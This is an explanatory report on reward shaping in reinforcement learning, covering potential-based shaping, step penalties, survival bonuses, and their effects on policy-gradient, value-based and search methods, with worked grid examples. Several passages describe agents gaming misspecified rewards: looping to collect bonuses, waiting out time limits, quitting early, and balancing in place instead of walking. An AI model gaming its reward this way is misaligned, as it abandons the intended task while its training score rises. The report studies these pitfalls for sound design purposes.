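# Reward shaping with immediate positive and negative rewards in reinforcement learning

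## What are immediate rewards, and how do agents learn from them?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, through trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. An immediate reward is one that arrives straight after an action. Researchers have trained agents this way to play board and video games, control simulated robots, defend computer networks and improve language models.

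Most tasks have a natural reward, such as a win at the end of a chess game, but it is often delayed and infrequent. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. They can give a bonus (a positive number) for an action that seems to help, a penalty (a negative number) for one that seems to hurt, or nothing at all. This choice affects how fast the agent learns, how well it does the task in the end, how much training runs differ from one another, and what unintended habits the agent develops. The effect also depends on the learning method, because methods use the same reward in quite different ways.

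### A small grid world

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a survey of the field, includes an example small enough to work through by hand. The world is a column of five cells, with a dead end at the top and the goal at the bottom. Entering either one ends the attempt. From each of the three cells between them, here numbered 1 to 3 from the top, the agent can move up or down. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

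The cell that the agent occupies is the state. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. One attempt, from the starting cell to either end of the column, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third move adds 0.81 to the return. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so an agent in cell 2 has no reason to prefer down to up. At γ = 1, delay does not reduce the return, so an agent in cell 2 gets the same return if it goes up first and comes back. Values between 0 and 1 favour the shortest path.

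The agent now starts in cell 1, and we compare Murphy's rewards with two variants. One gives a bonus of 0.1 for each move towards the goal, and the other applies a step penalty, the same negative reward at every step until the episode ends.

| Move | No intermediate reward | Progress bonus | Step penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down, to another middle cell | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Up, to another middle cell | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
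| Up, into the dead end | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Down, into the goal | +1 | +1.1 | +0.9 |

With γ = 0.9, three possible episodes then have these returns:

| Episode | No intermediate reward | Progress bonus | Step penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, three moves | 0.81 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| To the goal with one step back, five moves | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Straight into the dead end, one move | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

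All three schemes rank the episodes in the same order, but they differ in how soon the agent gets any information. Without intermediate rewards, the reward is sparse, meaning zero at most steps, and an untrained agent learns nothing until it happens to reach the goal. An agent that moves at random from cell 1 reaches the goal in a quarter of its episodes. With a hundred cells between the two ends, it would do so in one episode in 101. The progress bonus is a dense reward, meaning it is informative at most steps. Even the first move earns a different reward depending on its direction. The step penalty is harder to classify because it is never zero but is the same for good and bad moves, so the agent can learn from it only through the length of the episode.

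### Shaping rewards and the task score

In symbols, the agent trains on

r′ = r + F

where r is the task's own reward and F is the shaping reward, which may depend on the state, the action and the state that follows. The progress bonus sets F = 0.1 for downward moves and 0 otherwise. The step penalty sets F = −0.1 everywhere, and a survival bonus is its mirror image, the same positive number at every step until the episode ends. One family of choices for F, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. Outside it there is no general guarantee. Murphy's example is a soccer agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it again and again instead of trying to win.

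The same thing can happen in the five-cell column. Without a discount (γ = 1), the return under the progress bonus is 1.3 for the direct route and 1.4 for the route with one step back, because the agent collects the bonus twice for the same step forward. Each further step back and forth adds another 0.1. This is a reward loop, a cycle of behaviour that repeatedly collects a bonus without progress on the task, so the agent's training return rises as its performance gets worse.

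So the training return cannot serve as the measure of success. The task score has to be calculated separately, without the shaping rewards. In the column, it could be the share of episodes that reach the goal or the number of moves taken. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to protect simulated computer networks. Some agents received +1 whenever no machine was compromised, while others received −1 for each compromised machine plus penalties for defensive actions, so their totals were on different scales and could not be compared. The rewards could also miss attacks, because an attacker could take over a machine and the defender could clear it within one time step, before the simulator computed the reward. Bates and colleagues therefore scored each step by the largest number of compromised machines at any point in it, whatever reward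 the agent had trained on. If three machines were compromised midway and two at the end, the score was three.

Shaping is older than this notation. Wiewiora (2017) traces the technique to animal training in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*. In *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of a 1998 book on robot shaping by Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti, Shalizi notes that the word came from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, along with the vocabulary of "reinforcement". In *Robot Shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) connected simulated and real robots to a learning program and used reinforcement to shape them towards a behaviour chosen in advance. They got the best results when both the agent's architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of that behaviour. Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues covered exploration, battery recharging and the handling of objects in related work,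 *Incremental Robot Shaping*. In 1994, Maja Mataric presented *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, a conference paper on designing rewards to speed up learning.

### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient method raises or lowers the probability of each action the agent has tried, according to the reward that followed. The policy is usually a neural network with parameters θ (theta), and π(a | s) is the probability that the network assigns to action a in state s. The method changes θ to increase the expected return.

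The difficulty is that the return depends on the environment, whose workings the agent does not know and cannot differentiate. A small identity gets round this. The gradient of any probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, and with this substitution the gradient of the expected return becomes an average over episodes:

∇J = E[ R · ∇ log p(episode) ]

Here R is the return of the episode. The log-probability of an episode is a sum of terms for the environment's responses and the agent's actions. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so their gradient is zero, and only the policy's terms remain in the gradient. The agent can estimate the average by acting and recording what happens.

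REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, turns this into an update after each episode:

θ ← θ + η Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

The agent plays one episode. For each action k, it adds up the discounted rewards from that action to the end of the episode to get Gₖ. The sum excludes earlier rewards because the action cannot have caused them. The agent then shifts its parameters in the direction that makes the action more probable, by an amount proportional to Gₖ and to a small step size η (eta). If Gₖ is negative, the shift reverses and the action becomes less probable.

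An immediate reward counts toward the return for the action that produced it and, discounted, toward the return for every earlier action in the episode.

Suppose an agent starts in cell 3, next to the goal, and moves down with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ) and up otherwise. The parameter h starts at 0, so both moves are equally likely at first. The agent moves down and earns a reward of 1. The gradient of the log-probability of that move with respect to h is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With η = 0.2, h increases by 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, which raises the probability of moving down to about 0.525.

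Updates of this kind are noisy, because one episode is a small sample of the possible outcomes. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, a reference return b(s), from Gₖ. This does not change the average update. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and any number that multiplies all of them equally cancels out. A well-chosen baseline can greatly reduce the variance, however. The usual choice is V(s), the expected return from the state under the current policy. The return after an action minus this baseline is the advantage. If the baseline for cell 3 were 0.6, the successful move would have an advantage of 0.4 instead of a return of 1, and its probability would rise only to 0.51.

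The agent does not know V(s) and has to learn it. The learned estimate is the critic, and methods that combine it with a policy go by the name actor-critic. The critic can also stand in for the rest of the episode. In the simplest version the agent estimates the advantage after a single step as

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. The immediate reward r is then the only new observation of reward in the estimate, and the critic supplies everything that comes later. As Murphy explains, this makes the update less noisy but biased for as long as the critic is wrong. Many methods blend one-step estimates with longer ones to trade the two errors off.

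Language-model training often uses no critic. In group relative policy optimization, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model produces several answers to the same question, and their mean reward is the baseline. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25, and the advantages are 0.75 for the correct answers and −0.25 for the others. The method then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. Sparse rewards are still a problem, because if all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to learning from reward.

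Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that reuses each batch of experience for several updates. It stops pushing an action's probability in the favoured direction once that probability has changed by more than a set proportion since the agent collected the batch.

The main alternative is value-based learning. For example, a deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate the return that will follow each action in each state. It adjusts each estimate toward the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate.

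### Policy search

Another approach runs each candidate policy for whole episodes and compares the total rewards, without using a gradient through the action probabilities. This report calls this approach policy search, but Murphy counts policy gradients as policy search, as do Mannor, Rubinstein and Gat in *The Cross Entropy method for Fast Policy Search*.

Random search is the simplest version. The algorithm draws a random change ε to the parameters and tries it in both directions, once added and once subtracted. It runs an episode with each and moves the parameters towards the better one, in proportion to the difference. With N random changes per round, each scaled by a small number ν, the update is

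θ ← θ + (α/N) Σₖ [R(θ + νεₖ) − R(θ − νεₖ)] εₖ

where α is the step size and R is the total reward of an episode. Refinements to this scheme by Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, proved enough to match the best sample efficiency then reported on a set of simulated walking tasks, with policies that were plain linear functions instead of neural networks. One refinement divides each update by the standard deviation of the rewards in that round. As training a simulated humanoid progressed, small changes to a good policy could make the body fall early, and the totals varied more and more. Without the division, the steps at round 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the start.

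The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over candidate policies. It draws a sample, scores each member, keeps the best few per cent, and refits the distribution to those. Mannor and colleagues tested it in 2003 on mazes with a reward of −1 per move and a large penalty for trying to walk into a wall, and it found the optimal policy every time. However, the distribution can narrow too early. In a small demonstration in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the method drew 500 candidates, kept 50, and settled on a poor policy. Adding constant noise in each round fixed this from all three starting points. *Follow the Winners* (2026) adapts the method to reinforcement fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model by reward, and does so without a critic.

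Evolution strategies work much like random search on a larger scale. The algorithm makes many copies of the policy, adds random noise to each copy's parameters, runs an episode with each, and moves the original parameters towards the copies that earned high returns. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, spread the copies over 1,440 parallel workers and trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On most Atari games, the method matched the final performance of an actor-critic method but used three to ten times as much data.

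For shaping, what matters most about these methods is how little of the reward record they use. A policy gradient can credit each action with the rewards that came after it. Random search and evolution strategies use one number per episode, so it makes no difference whether a bonus arrived on the second step or the last. Salimans and colleagues count this indifference to sparse or dense rewards as an advantage, and they point to another for long episodes: the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, while theirs does not depend on it. (The cross-entropy method can go either way. Mannor and colleagues also scored each state by the rewards from that state onwards, and learning became much faster.)

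Shaping can help or harm policy search by changing how whole episodes rank against each other. The search needs some candidates to score higher than others, or it has no basis for selection. In the five-cell column, a policy that goes down to cell 3 and then turns back to the dead end scores 0 without shaping, the same as a policy that enters the dead end at once. With the progress bonus, their undiscounted totals are 0.2 and 0, so the search can select the first policy over the second.

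### Measuring the outcome

A single average would hide much of what shaping does. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) compared several common algorithms and found that those with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. Five measures matter for comparing reward schemes, and all are best computed from the task score.

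Learning speed is the amount of training an agent needs to reach a given score, and final task score is the agent's score when training ends. A reward scheme can do well on one and badly on the other. Learning speed can also vary widely between runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. Mania and colleagues trained their humanoid with a hundred seeds. A quarter of the runs reached the target within 13 minutes and half within 21, while the rest took longer or never reached it.

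The spread of scores across runs, each a complete training from one seed, shows how much the result depends on luck. The usual measure here is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the runs' scores. Chan and colleagues prefer it to the standard deviation because training results often have two peaks, one near the starting level and one near the final level. If four runs out of ten end at 0.1 and six at 0.9, the mean is 0.58, a score that no run had, while the interquartile range is 0.8. However, the interquartile range can miss less frequent failures. If only two of the ten runs fail, it drops to zero. Bates and colleagues trained 25 runs for each condition, rescaled the scores, and computed the spread over the last fifth of training.

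Stability over training time refers to how little the score fluctuates within a run. Chan and colleagues measure it by taking the change in score from each evaluation to the next, which removes the general upward trend, and then computing the interquartile range of those changes within a moving window. If a run is unstable, the designer has to test the policy often to find the point where it performs best.

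The conditional value at risk at the 5% level is the average result over a trained policy's worst 5% of episodes. Bates and colleagues ran each final policy for 1,000 episodes, so the worst 5% are the 50 episodes with the most compromised machines. Two policies with the same mean can differ sharply on this measure, and a rare disaster may matter more to a network defender than the mean.

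## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

The reward loop in the five-cell column was possible because stepping back cost nothing, so an obvious repair is to charge for it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how large the charge has to be. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with higher numbers for states that look better. The shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is then the discounted change in potential:

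F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the task's own discount factor. Whatever potentials the designer picks, the best policies are the same with this shaping as without it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of F has this property in every environment.

### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, and add up its discounted shaping rewards:

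[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later potential except the last. The sum collapses to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot affect Φ(s₀), because it has not acted yet. The other term goes to zero in an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, and in a task with episodes the designer can make it zero by a rule described below. Shaping then lowers the return of every episode by Φ(s₀). All policies shift by the same amount and keep their order, so near-best policies also stay near-best, as Klassen (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Because the sum simplifies this way for every possible episode, the argument also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings.

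Suppose, for example, that γ = 0.9 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. An agent at distance 2 that steps closer receives 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. If it then steps back to distance 2, it receives 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8. It receives 1 for the final step into the goal. The table compares the discounted shaping totals with those of a plain bonus of 1 for each step closer.

| Behaviour from distance 2 | Potential-based shaping | Plain bonus |
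|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 2 | 1.90 |
| One step closer, one back, then to the goal | 2 | 2.54 |
| Back and forth forever | 2 | 5.26 |

Potential-based shaping gives none of these behaviours an advantage, so which one is best depends only on the task's own reward. Under the plain bonus, a goal reward of 1 raises the direct route's return to only 2.80, and the goal reward would have to exceed about 3.7 to make the agent stop looping.

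Under potential-based shaping, a single lap still earns 1.1 − 0.72 = 0.38, which exactly offsets the value lost by collecting everything else two steps later. With γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the value of later rewards, and a lap earns zero.

The zero-sum lap also gives an intuition for why no other form works in every task. Suppose there is no discount and the shaping rewards around some cycle add up to more than zero. Then, in a task with a small enough goal reward, circling is better than reaching the goal. If the shaping rewards add up to less than zero, they will discourage circling in a task where it is slightly better than any other behaviour. Only a reward that sums to zero around every cycle avoids both problems, and any such reward is a difference of potentials. Parr (2024) also says in *Shaping*, another set of slides, that any other shaping reward can be exploited in some environment.

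Other added rewards can also leave the best policy unchanged in particular tasks. For example, adding F = r doubles every reward and does not change the best policy, but the designer has to know r to do this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) reviews later work on how far the potential itself can vary. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can change during training without changing the best policy. Potentials that depend on the action are harder to handle. In the original version, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action. A later method for converting arbitrary rewards into action-dependent potentials turned out to preserve the best choice only for the first action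 of an episode.

### When an episode ends

The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent can influence both. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, describes a choice between two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a state with potential 0, it receives 100 + 10γ for the first and 1,000γ for the second. The second total is larger for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, so the best policy under shaping ends in the state with no reward.

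Grześ solves this problem by setting the potential of the final state to zero, so that the shaping reward on the last move cancels whatever potential the agent has built up. Dropping the shaping reward on the last move would not work, because the states just before the end can have equally uneven potentials. The potential is set to zero wherever an episode stops, even if it stops only because training reached a time limit. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it and continue.

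The time limit matters less when it is long. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained PPO agents to cross small grid worlds with a limit of 324 steps and kept the ordinary potential at the cut-off. With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the leftover term to at most about 4% of the largest potential.

If terminal states have zero potential and all other potentials are negative, the agent gets a positive shaping reward for entering any terminal state, even a bad one. In the five-cell column, cell 1 is three steps from the goal and next to the dead end. With the potentials from the example above, entering the dead end earns an immediate shaping reward of 0 + 3 = 3, while a step towards the goal earns only 1.2. The discounted shaping totals of the two routes are equal, so the goal's own reward still makes it the better choice. But an untrained agent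 encounters the 3 first. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that this would cause extra deaths early in training in a world with a strip of lava. With a potential based on straight-line distance, their agents did die in the lava more than twice as often in that phase.

### The same thing as different starting values

In value-based learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates. Q-learning, on which the deep Q-network is based, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return for each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a Q-learner that starts with the estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards with one that starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping rewards.

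Suppose both learners move from distance 2 to distance 1, with Q₀ = 0 everywhere and no task reward. Each learner changes its estimate in proportion to an error, which is the reward plus the discounted best next estimate, minus the current estimate. The shaped learner's error is 1.1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.1. The other learner's error is 0 + 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1. Wiewiora showed by induction that the errors also match on every later move, provided both learners have the same experiences.

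The tables still differ by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for all actions in a state. Most rules for choosing actions, including picking the one with the highest estimate, depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so with these rules the two learners behave identically. For a small table, Wiewiora advises skipping the shaping and writing the potentials in at the start. A neural network has no table to fill in, so shaping may still be more practical there.

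The equivalence also explains how a valid potential can slow learning. Initial estimates that are too low can make an agent settle for whatever it tried first, and Wiewiora cites earlier work in which such an agent may take exponentially long to find the goal for the first time.

### Effect on a policy gradient

In a policy gradient without a critic, the shaping rewards from action k onwards collapse in the same way as before. With a final potential of zero, the shaped return is

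G′ₖ = Gₖ − Φ(sₖ)

With potential-based shaping, the return becomes the ordinary return minus a number that depends only on the state, so the potential acts as a baseline. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) that the shaping therefore leaves the average update unchanged, though it can raise or lower the update's variance.

A one-step task shows how large the difference can be. The agent picks one of two actions with equal probability. One pays 1, the other pays 0, and the episode ends. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second, measured along a single parameter that favours the first. Multiplying by the shaped return gives these updates, before the step size:

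| Potential of the starting state | Update after the paying action | Update after the other action | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

A potential of 0.5, the average reward, removes the noise, while a potential of 2 multiplies the variance by nine. Gupta and colleagues point out that using the return of the best policy as the potential, a choice that Ng and colleagues recommended, can easily increase the variance because an untrained policy earns far less.

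*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, separates baselines from reward shaping because a baseline leaves the agent's objective unchanged. Without a critic, however, potential-based shaping acts as a baseline too. When rewards are sparse and the agent has never reached the goal, shaping changes its returns from zero to −Φ(sₖ). The agent then updates its policy, but the updates average out to zero and contain no information about how to improve the policy.

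A critic changes the picture. If it is exact, shaping has no effect on the advantages at all, as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) show in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The expected return after each action falls by Φ(s), the expected return of the state falls by Φ(s) too, and the difference stays the same. But a critic is never exact early in training. Write V̂ for its current estimate. The one-step advantage with shaping is

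r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s) = r + γ[V̂(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [V̂(s) + Φ(s)]

The agent updates its policy as if the critic's estimates were higher by Φ everywhere. If V̂ starts near zero, Φ initially provides most of the value estimate. At distance 2, a step closer has an estimated advantage of 1.1 and a step away, to distance 3, has an estimated advantage of −0.7, even though the agent has never seen the goal. This is how potential-based shaping can speed up an actor-critic method, but a misleading potential affects the updates in the same way. As the critic learns the shaped returns, its estimates come to offset the potential and the effect fades.

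Schulman and colleagues use a weight λ between 0 and 1 to blend estimates of different lengths, a method that PPO commonly uses. At λ = 1 the critic serves only as a baseline, so the potential cannot change the average update. Below 1, errors in the critic bias the update, and the potential can increase or reduce that bias. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used λ = 0.95. Their software rescaled rewards during training, so the equation above holds only approximately. Their critic received only a small patch of the grid, while the potential came from the full map, so the critic had to learn values that depended on information missing from its input.

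### Effect on policy search

Potential-based shaping can lose all its benefit for methods that compare whole episodes. If every episode starts in the same state and the search ranks candidates by discounted return, shaping adds the same constant to every score. This constant drops out when random search subtracts one score from another.

In the five-cell column, the plain progress bonus helped the search distinguish a policy that reached cell 3 from one that entered the dead end immediately. Potential-based shaping gives both policies the same total, so the theorem rules out the partial credit that made the bonus useful to the search.

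The total shaping reward can still differ between policies in two cases. First, if an episode hits its time limit and the designer leaves the last potential in place, a policy that stopped nearer the goal scores higher. Second, if the rewards are added up without a discount while F still contains γ, each step leaves a small amount equal to −(1 − γ) times the potential of the state the agent enters. With negative potentials, this amount is positive and rewards the agent for taking longer. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, an agent that stays at its starting distance from the goal until time runs out collects 3.24 in this way, while an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 0.1. A training curve that plots undiscounted shaped rewards can therefore make the failing agent look better.

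### Same best policy, different training

The theorem concerns which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy sooner, or at all in the time available. Learning can fail even with an ideal potential, where Φ is the return of the best policy from each state. In a deterministic world, the best action then always earns a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every worse action earns less, so the agent could in principle learn from immediate rewards alone. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this potential with Q-learning on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its starting estimates were 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1.

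The reason is that if all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate when its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it when the reward is below that threshold. Shaping guides the agent well when moves towards higher potential receive rewards above the threshold and all other moves receive rewards below it. To achieve this, Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. The constant doesn't change preferences between these non-final states, but it shifts all the ordinary shaping rewards by the same amount, so the designer can line them up with the threshold.

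The constant is subtracted from the reward at the end of the episode. In the earlier example, adding 10 to every potential except the goal's changes the reward for standing still at distance 2 from 0.2 to −0.8, the reward for a step closer from 1.1 to 0.1, and the reward for the step into the goal from 1 to −9. Going to the goal and looping forever still have equal shaping totals, now −8 each, but the agent receives a very different sequence of rewards than before.

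Müller and Kudenko tested three starting values on a grid with a reward only at the goal. For each value, only the matching constant led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. With a reward of −1 per step instead, the matching constant again did best, but some runs succeeded quickly and others never did. That constant lowered the potentials by about 20, so ending an episode in any way, including by reaching the time limit, gave a large bonus. Agents in the failed runs kept returning to where time had once run out.

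The constant also affected how well deep Q-networks learned Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The networks learned faster than without shaping when the constant lowered the step rewards or left them unchanged. When it raised the step rewards, performance was close to zero, probably because the constant made the potentials negative and so rewarded the agent for dropping the pole.

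It is less clear how far this carries over to policy gradients. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's conditions, some PPO agents with a narrow view got stuck in loops and never learned the task, even though the potential was based on the true shortest path. The small reward for standing still was an obvious possible cause, but the loops remained when the researchers shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized.

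A potential can also help early in training and hurt later. In *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014) used the Mountain Car task, in which a weak car has to back away from the goal to gain momentum before it can climb the hill. They gave a value-based learner a deliberately flawed potential that rose towards the goal. Over the first fifth of training, the learned policies needed about 380 steps per episode, against 785 without shaping. Over the last fifth, they needed 290 against 185. The learner collected its experience by acting at random in both cases, so the potential affected only how the value estimates developed, not exploration. Its influence had not worn off after 100 episodes.

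## How does a constant reward or penalty at every step change behaviour?

A penalty or survival bonus of c per step changes the undiscounted return of a T-step episode by cT. If every episode has the same length, all policies gain or lose the same amount and keep their ranking. This also holds with discounting. In an endless task, for example, every policy's return changes by c/(1 − γ).

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step can change the ranking of policies when the agent's actions affect when the episode ends. Each further step earns another c, so a bonus favours long episodes and a penalty favours short ones. Whether this helps depends on whether episodes end in failure or success. A bonus can help a walking robot, whose episodes usually end when it falls over, but it can discourage a delivery robot from reaching its destination, because arriving ends the episode.

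Adding a constant c to the reward at every step would not change the best policy if the last step added c/(1 − γ) instead of c. That final amount equals the discounted value of receiving c forever, so the agent would neither gain nor lose reward from the constant by finishing. The constant would then be potential-based shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state except the final one. Ordinary survival bonuses and step penalties leave out this final amount, so they can change the best policy.

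### Two thresholds

Suppose a goal worth 10 is five steps away, entering it ends the episode, and the time limit is 100 steps. There is no discount. With a survival bonus b, going straight to the goal earns 10 + 5b, and waiting for the time limit earns 100b. Waiting pays more when

100b > 10 + 5b, which means b > 10/95 ≈ 0.105

Now add a worthless exit one step away, and replace the bonus with a step penalty p. The goal earns 10 − 5p and the exit earns −p. Quitting pays more when

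−p > 10 − 5p, which means p > 2.5

| Constant per step | Straight to the goal | Wait for the limit | Take the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **10** | 0 | 0 |
| +0.05 | **10.25** | 5 | 0.05 |
| +0.2 | 11 | **20** | 0.2 |
| −1 | **5** | −100 | −1 |
| −3 | −5 | −300 | **−3** |

Even when the bonus is below the threshold, an agent that can keep track of time does best by waiting for 95 steps and then walking to the goal, which earns 10 + 100b.

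The bonus threshold falls as the time limit grows, to about 0.01 at 1,000 steps. The penalty threshold depends on how quickly the agent can reach the goal. A half-trained agent that needs 50 steps does better by quitting once the penalty exceeds 10/49, or about 0.2. A step penalty of 1 is therefore safe for a skilled agent, but it can teach a half-trained agent to quit before it learns to reach the goal quickly.

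Discounting makes a survival bonus safer because the later steps of a long wait count for less. With γ = 0.9, the bonus threshold rises to about 1.11. The penalty threshold falls slightly, to about 2.12, because the goal's reward comes later than the exit.

### Positive and negative rewards in imitation learning

An experiment in imitation learning comes close to isolating the effect of the reward's sign. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a second network estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert's demonstrations rather than the agent. The agent's reward increases with D. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and another, log D, is always negative.

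Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, compared these formulas on five small grid tasks. They trained the agents with PPO, using three seeds per condition and 20 test episodes per seed. They also ran controls with D fixed at 0.5, so the agent received the same reward at every step and learned nothing about the expert. In the first two tasks, an episode ends only when the agent succeeds or reaches the time limit. In the other three, the agent can also end it by opening the wrong door or touching lava.

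| Reward at each step | Empty room | Key and locked door | Red door among four | Red door, then blue | Room with lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

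With positive rewards, episodes ran to the time limit in all five tasks. Jena and colleagues explain this with the example of an agent that gets a fixed reward for each expert-like move and nothing for any other. One step from the goal, the agent gets more reward by alternating between the two kinds of move than by finishing, as long as the discount factor γ is above 0.618. Designers usually set γ close to 1.

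A constant penalty was enough for the agent to solve the empty room without demonstrations. The agent failed completely when it had to open the red door before the blue one, because opening the blue door first ended the episode sooner. Jena and colleagues suggest that in the task with four doors, the agent simply went to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time.

Jena and colleagues' remedy is the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for expert-like steps and negative for others. It had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in every task, but with three seeds, a difference such as 0.97 against 0.93 means little. An earlier method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, learns a reward for the state after an episode ends, much like the lump sum described above. It succeeded in only 26% of test episodes with the four doors, which Jena and colleagues attribute to it not distinguishing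 a good ending from a bad one.

### Survival bonuses for simulated bodies

Designers often give simulated walkers a survival bonus because a fall ends the episode. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, on top of rewards for moving forward and penalties for effort. They used TD3, an actor-critic method, with ten runs per condition, and tested every policy without the bonus to make the scores comparable.

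The bonus of 1 gave by far the best score. Without a bonus, the walker fell forward, because a basic gait was too hard to discover. With a bonus of 5, it balanced on the spot instead of walking. Standing still for the full 1,000 time steps would have earned 5,000 in bonuses. Reda and colleagues cite an earlier report by Mania and colleagues that survival bonuses can trap some algorithms in poor solutions. The best value depends on the size of the other rewards, so a bonus of 1 won't necessarily work best in other tasks.

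A reward formula can also include a survival bonus without an explicit survival term. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward of 1 − f, where f is a cost, to train a simulated muscle-driven body. The constant 1 rewards the agent for every step it survives. To test how strong this incentive was, the researchers also trained a policy for survival alone. Its episodes averaged 935 ± 19 steps, compared with 922 ± 12 under the ordinary reward. The survival-only policy used more muscle effort and broke more operating limits. In this task, then, the constant already gave the agent about as much incentive to survive as it could use.

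*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) uses recorded patient data to train a controller for mechanical ventilators. Its designers wanted to reward days free of the ventilator, which are known only at the end. A single final reward either swamped the short-term rewards or, when they made it smaller, had too little influence on early decisions, so they gave it at every step instead. That would normally favour longer episodes, but this reward shrinks to zero as the episode approaches its maximum length. The reward for avoiding death doesn't shrink in this way, so the designers considered it unsuitable to give at every step.

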